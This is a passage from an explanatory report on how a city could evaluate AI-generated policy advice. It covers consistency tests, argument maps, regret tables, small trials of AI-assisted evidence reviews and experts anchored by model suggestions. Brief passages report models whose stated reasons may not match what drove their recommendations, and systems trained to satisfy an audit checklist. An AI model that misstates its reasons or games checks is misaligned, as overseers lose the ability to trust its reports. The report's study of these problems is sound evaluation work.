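To compare vendors, the city should first measure how consistent each system is with itself. Suppose two systems each choose from the 100 pairs of applicants twice. Each picks the same applicant both times in 90 pairs, but the two systems agree with each other in only 70. If they were the same product, they would agree in about 90. The 20-pair gap is probably a real difference, so council staff should read the pairs on which the systems disagree before signing a contract. They should also repeat the test after every update, because even closely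 related models can differ. In the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, two sizes of the same Llama model differed by 26 percentage points in how often they recommended force when there were three options.

How staff use a model also matters. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes four ways in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI.

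| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | Implicit relationships and assumptions that the AI models missed |
| A statistical model that groups words | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| A customised GPT-4 chatbot working with analysts | 713 labelled points, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labelled points and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into 9 |

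All four methods found the same core areas, including human rights and security, which is some evidence that those areas are really in the documents. The number of themes is less informative, because the researchers wrote the criteria for merging 57 into 9, and other criteria could have produced 15. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a method. If the city used a script to summarise 2,000 residents' comments on the housing rules, whoever wrote the merging instructions could decide whether "fear of losing my place in the queue" stayed a separate theme or was merged into "concerns about fairness".

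### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

A failed consistency test counts against relying on the system for that kind of question, whichever goal the council prefers. It counts more when the failures are large or frequent. If P and Q have almost equal claims, switching between them may be no worse than drawing lots. Caseworkers are not perfectly consistent either, and the nuclear benchmark had no human answers to compare with the models' 43%. The city could give caseworkers some of the same files twice, a few months apart, and use their consistency as a baseline.

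But if the memo presents Q as the clear choice when another run would have picked P, the council is choosing by chance without knowing it. The unstable St. Louis rankings in *Street-Level AI* would have had the same effect if officials had used them.

Asking a system nine times and taking the majority answer can reduce random variation. The memo should report the vote split, such as nine to nothing or five to four. But repetition does not remove a preference for whichever file comes first unless the evaluator also changes the order.

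Passing is weaker evidence than failing, partly because testers can miss rare faults. A system that fails on 1% of cases will pass all of 100 randomly chosen tests about 37% of the time, and all of 300 about 5% of the time. Testers can find more faults by searching for them deliberately. Fluri and colleagues adjusted chess positions to make the program's evaluations diverge, and found up to nine times as many failures as by random sampling.

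Perfectly consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in the nuclear escalation scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of responses. In the invented city, a system that always follows rule C would pass every test in the table of five changes. It would ignore names, wording and the order of the files, and it would drop Q as soon as Q found a home. But it would always give the last available place to R and leave P, who has a 10% chance of finding a home without help, on the street. The nurse would think this advice was bad, even though it would seem fair to the man who has waited six years.

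## Judging how advice was reached and what it does to decisions

Consistency tests compare a system's answers but not its reasons. An evaluator can also examine the reasons in the memo and watch how the council uses them, since advice that reads well may not improve decisions.

### Planning as argument

Rittel thought of planning as a kind of argument, in which people raise questions, propose answers and give reasons. In 1968 he conceived a tool to support it, the issue-based information system (IBIS). In IBIS, an issue is a question in dispute, a position is one possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Part of an IBIS map for the invented city might look like this.

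| Issue | Position | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get the last place? | P | P has only a 10% chance of a home without it | P has a 40% chance of losing the home anyway |
| | Q | Q gains the most from a place | Q has the best prospects of the three with a place, and may need help less than P |
| | R | R has waited six years | R may simply have heard about the list early |
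| Is a home in two years the right measure of gain? | Yes | The city's records can settle it | It ignores harm to the people turned away |

The last issue comes from the argument for Q. A council member who had never thought about the measure can now see that the case for Q depends on it.

The map contains no weights, so it cannot be used on its own to pick an applicant. Large maps are also hard to use. Rittel admitted that people got lost in the cross-references and had no overview of which issues remained open. Still, an evaluator can compare the map with the memo. If the map has four serious arguments for R and the memo has only one, the evaluator should ask why the other three were left out.

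### Who may judge quality

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) asked who should check scientific advice when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They were writing about environmental risks, but the description fits the housing decision well.

Funtowicz and Ravetz sort problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake. When both are low, routine methods work, and specialists and users can check the results. In the middle range, people hire a professional such as an engineer, and the client helps judge the work. When either is high, Funtowicz and Ravetz call the work post-normal science. They want everyone with a stake to join an "extended peer community" that judges the process, the people and the purpose behind the advice as well as the product.

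Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument is partly practical. Local residents, for example, were the first to notice the pattern of vague symptoms that doctors now call Lyme disease. Critics may object that residents lack theory and have interests of their own, but Funtowicz and Ravetz answer that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice. This is a good reason to include both groups, but the city still needs a way to weigh their views when they disagree. An applicant may know better than any analyst why tenants leave a certain building, and still be a poor judge of the statistics behind a forecast.

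Funtowicz and Ravetz also argue that nobody can realistically separate facts from values in such cases. That goes too far for plain facts in the housing memo, such as the number of applicants, but it is a fair warning about figures such as "expected benefit".

Funtowicz describes a "pedigree" matrix for recording how good a piece of information is. Each column covers one phase in producing or using the information and ranks the possible ways of carrying it out. For the forecast that 85 tenants will keep their homes, one column might rank "the city's own tenancy records" above "an informed guess". A reader of the memo would then know where the 85 came from.

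### Four checks on the memo

The city can turn these ideas into checks that don't require anyone to agree on the best rule.

| Check | How to carry it out | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Options covered | Collect options from stakeholders before they see the memo, then look for each one | The memo leaves out a lottery |
| Assumptions stated | Ask the staff who would run the plan what has to go right | The forecast silently assumes that landlords will renew every lease |
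| Opposing reasons fairly put | Have supporters of each rule read the passage about it | The case for C is a single sentence about tradition |
| Sources traceable | Follow a random sample of claims to the original page | The link leads to a real study of a different kind of housing |

Assumptions are probably the easiest to miss. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) gives the example of a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. But figures on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to one provider. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

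Gilbert blames such failures on questions that nobody asked. But Gilbert also reports that probation staff objected at the time, so the ministry had heard at least some of the doubts. The people in charge can ignore an assumption even when a memo states it clearly.

The reasons in an AI system's memo may also not describe what led to the recommendation, because they are themselves text that the model has generated. Pradhan and colleagues, for instance, found that models criticising a user's view usually did not mention having one of their own. If the memo recommends B because rents are steady, and the system still recommends B after the evaluator changes that premise, steady rents were probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

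### Comparing options across many futures

The city cannot check its assumption about rents in advance. Forecast scoring can show whether the system has predicted rents well before, but the next two years may be unlike the past. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for situations like this, where people do not know or cannot agree on the odds. The method aims at better decisions rather than predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for wicked problems.

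Stakeholders first list their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to run every option through a large number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which each option fails. The stakeholders use the results to improve the options, and the cycle repeats. In an early application, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither, across 1,611 simulated futures. All of these futures reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust by two different criteria.

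Suppose the system in the invented city drops its single forecast. For each option, it instead estimates how many of 100 households will still have a home after two years if rents hold steady and how many will if rents rise. An option's regret in each future is the gap between its result and the best result any option achieves in that future.

| Rule | Steady rents | Rising rents | Worst result | Regret if steady | Regret if rising | Largest regret |
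|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 58 | 58 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 80 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 20 |

A council that wants the best worst case should choose A, because at least 58 households keep their homes whatever happens to rents. A council that wants the smallest maximum regret should choose B. It can fall at most 13 households short of the best it could have achieved under B, compared with 18 under A and 20 under C.

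Two memos based on identical tables could therefore disagree on whether A or B is "the most robust option". The advice should include the table and state which rule was used. Otherwise the council cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects a finding about housing or only a particular attitude to risk.

Neither rule uses probabilities, which is an advantage if nobody trusts the available ones but ignores useful information if somebody has good ones. If p is the chance that rents rise, the expected number of households is 62 − 4p under A and 80 − 35p under B, so B has the higher expected number when p is below about 58%. A member who thinks rising rents are unlikely but still prefers A is being cautious, and more research on rents may not change their mind.

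C does worse than A on this measure in both futures. That doesn't refute the man who has waited six years, because he never argued that C would produce more lasting tenancies.

The result also depends on which options are in the table. Suppose a resident proposes holding back part of the budget to cover rent increases, and 64 households would then keep their homes in either future. Adding this plan raises B's largest regret from 13 to 19. The new plan's largest regret is 16 and its worst result is 64, so it beats A, B and C under both rules. A memo that left it out would mislead the council even if every calculation were correct.

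Analysts often look for plans that can change with events. The city might start with B, watch rents, and switch to rule A for later vacancies if rents rise more than 5% in a year, though it could not undo the first 100 choices.

### Trials with and without the system

A well-reasoned memo may make no difference to the people who read it. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to compare people working with the system to people working without it. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out only those that are not feasible or appropriate.

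Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) report a very small experiment of this kind in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*. They ran it with two British government departments in early 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience and the same briefing separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Only one of them used AI tools.

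| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting them | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI finished in 23% less time. They were 36 hours ahead before revisions, but spent almost nine of those hours repairing the draft. Reviewers found the AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". They thought the human draft did more to connect the studies.

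Egan and colleagues judged the final versions of the two reviews similar in quality. Each review identified six ways in which technology affects growth, four of them on shared themes, and two of the three conclusions in each were alike. But the reviews drew on very different studies. One used 20 and the other 22, with only four in common. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the other. Both lists looked credible, and nobody could say which was better because no definitive list exists for such a broad question.

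The trial had only one person on each side, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the difference between two people. The reviewers also seem to have known which report was which, and several said they felt more suspicious of the AI-assisted one. The tools, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. A more recent test by Avis et al. (2026) covered three types of AI tool and 19 research products for development and diplomacy. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use on complex, many-sided questions.

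*PolicyPulse* (Colby, Okwara and colleagues, 2025) had more participants but gave them much less time. Its tool uses a language model to sort Reddit discussions into themes, with quotations. Eleven policy experts spent 10 to 15 minutes researching one topic with the tool and another in their own way, in random order. They recorded about two more themes on average with the tool. Eight rated its ease of analysis positively and seven its speed, while data quality received the fewest positive ratings. The experts wanted to know who the Reddit users were, and two worried that they would be mostly young.

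The number of themes is weak evidence of better research. The tool prompts the model for nine themes and then for nine subtopics, so anyone who copies from the screen will have a long list. In a housing memo, one theme the department had overlooked would be worth more than five it already knew about. Colby and colleagues did not have independent judges grade the experts' worksheets.

Some British civil servants have used such tools on live questions. Policy Atlas, from the research foundation Nesta, searches and summarises academic and policy documents. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 40 people in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office used the tool. Roughly 100 people across government had tried it by September 2026, according to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*.

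Users mostly valued the tool for orienting themselves quickly and seeing what other countries had done. One research officer said that it had saved a great deal of time but that weighing the evidence took as long as ever. Policy Atlas and Kanders conclude that the tool speeds up the search and leaves the judgement to people. This is plausible but relies heavily on one user's remark. They describe no comparison group, and because they interviewed people who had completed real tasks, they may have missed anyone who gave up.

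### When experts follow the model

Saving time is less attractive if people save it by thinking less. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied this with four policy experts and long interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics in four interviews. The pair who saw GPT-4's suggestions listed 12 topics, most of them the model's, while the pair without suggestions listed 27. All four then agreed on a joint list of 20, five of which the model had missed completely. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up little of the text.

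Next, each expert assigned those topics to the paragraphs of two more interviews, one with the model's suggestions and one without. The table shows how closely each expert agreed with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa and expressed as a percentage.

| Expert | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
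| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% |

The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, meaning they tended to stay close to the first answer they saw.

The suggestions very probably influenced the experts, although the effect ranged from almost nothing for the third expert to 55 points for the fourth. Whether the influence was harmful is less clear, because many paragraphs could reasonably carry several labels, and an expert may accept a good label they would not have thought of alone. No two experts labelled the same interview unaided, so the study doesn't show how often they would have agreed with each other. If that figure were also about 44%, the model's suggestions would look like another expert's opinion, and the concern would be that all the experts were now following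 the same opinion.

The British Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute have used a design that helps to measure how much seeing a tool's output influences reviewers. They evaluated a tool that finds themes in text, first against analysts who had not seen its output, and then in a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend it. If such a tool matched 70% of the analysts' work and 90% of the amended version, and the texts were similar, much of the 20-point gap would come from reviewers leaving in place what they would not have written themselves. An evaluator who measured only the 90% would overestimate the tool's accuracy.

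The city could ask half its officials to write down a provisional view before they read the memo and let the other half read it straight away. If the first group ends up split between A and B while nearly everyone in the second group chooses B, the memo's timing is affecting the advice that reaches the council.

### Why reliance is hard to score

Researchers often judge decision support by whether people rely on it appropriately, following good advice and rejecting bad. To measure this, they need to know which advice was good.

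In the earlier example, rules A and B agree on 60 of the 100 pairs of applicants. A system always recommends rule B's choice, and a caseworker follows it in those 60 pairs and in 20 of the other 40.

| What the caseworker did | Pairs, if B is the right rule | Pairs, if A is the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 80 | 60 |
| Followed bad advice | 0 | 20 |
| Rejected good advice | 20 | 0 |
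| Rejected bad advice | 0 | 20 |

The budget officer thinks the caseworker relied on the system too little, while the nurse thinks the caseworker relied on it too much. Surveys of trust don't help, because high trust is good only if the system deserves it.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) raise other objections, drawn from medicine, in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure misses. The system may play a different role in a study than on the ward, and it may handle only a fraction of the clinician's task. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a doctor to order a useful test. Clinicians also find unplanned uses for a system, such as showing an explanation to a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance where they fit, but would use them in more realistic studies that follow people's work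 to the end. Their position paper offers arguments and examples but no new trial.

A council could likewise benefit from the memo while rejecting its recommendation. If members ask about hospital admissions because of the memo and then vote for A, a score for reliance would count that as a failure.

Where the facts can be checked, an evaluator can test whether staff rely on the system too much. The evaluator could put five wrong figures into a practice memo, count how many staff catch, and tell them about the errors afterwards. For the disputed part, the evaluator can record how many options officials discussed, whether they can state the best case against their own choice, and how far the memo changed their recommendations. A system that left officials unable to explain the other side would be poor support for any council, though none of these measures can show that the final choice was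 right.

### The CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) addresses the people who use the system. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that officials decide what the model is for and remain able to work without it. Rigour means treating its output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. A named person must answer for each decision to which the model contributed. For fairness, officials should ask whom the model is likely to under-represent and look elsewhere for information about them. They should also disclose how they used the model, giving more detail the more it shaped the substance. An official who had a model correct the memo's grammar needs to say less than one who had it weigh rule A against rule B.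 Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that a model helped them gather material and wrote the first draft of their summary table.

It is useful as a current standard mainly because an auditor can turn it into questions, such as who checked the rent forecast and when the department last wrote such a memo without AI. The second question matters because Fourie and colleagues worry that officials will gradually lose the skill, and a trial lasting 15 minutes or even three months is unlikely to detect that loss. But they present no evidence that departments that follow the principles make better policy, and two departments could both comply fully and recommend opposite rules.

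### Can a tidy process produce bad advice?

A memo can meet every item on a checklist and still give the council poor guidance. It might list nine options, state its assumptions, quote each side and link every claim, but leave out the important option. Developers who know the checklist can also train a system to produce text that satisfies it. The council may then trust the memo more than it would have trusted a page of rough notes.

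Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* warns that fluent summaries can make weak evidence look certain. Nesta's developers first had a language model give each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not see the reasons for them. The developers replaced the stars with a ranking by type of evidence, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, with deductions for faults such as small samples.

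The new scores are easier to understand and to challenge. But the tool assigns the type from a document's title and abstract, so a careless review can outrank a careful set of interviews. The developers acknowledge that lower-ranked evidence is sometimes what a policymaker needs. If the city wants to know why tenants leave, ten honest conversations with former tenants may be more useful than a review of trials in other countries.

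Defenders of process can reply that the alternative is usually worse. Gilbert recalls policies that four men from the same school put together overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. Some of those policies may have been good, but nobody outside the room could have told, because the men kept no record of the options they had dismissed or the evidence they had used. With a proper record, critics can at least find any mistakes.

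The evaluator can also test the checklist by taking a sound memo, deleting the lottery, weakening the case for C and swapping two citations, then giving copies to some reviewers with the checklist and others without it. If both groups find the same flaws, the checklist adds paperwork with little benefit.

That test covers only the flaws somebody thought to plant. Perhaps the building with the 100 places doesn't allow dogs, and some of the people rule A puts first would rather sleep outside than give up their dogs. A model's advice might leave this out, and a reviewer at city hall could complete the whole checklist without noticing. Someone staying in the shelter would probably point it out within minutes if the city asked them to read the memo.
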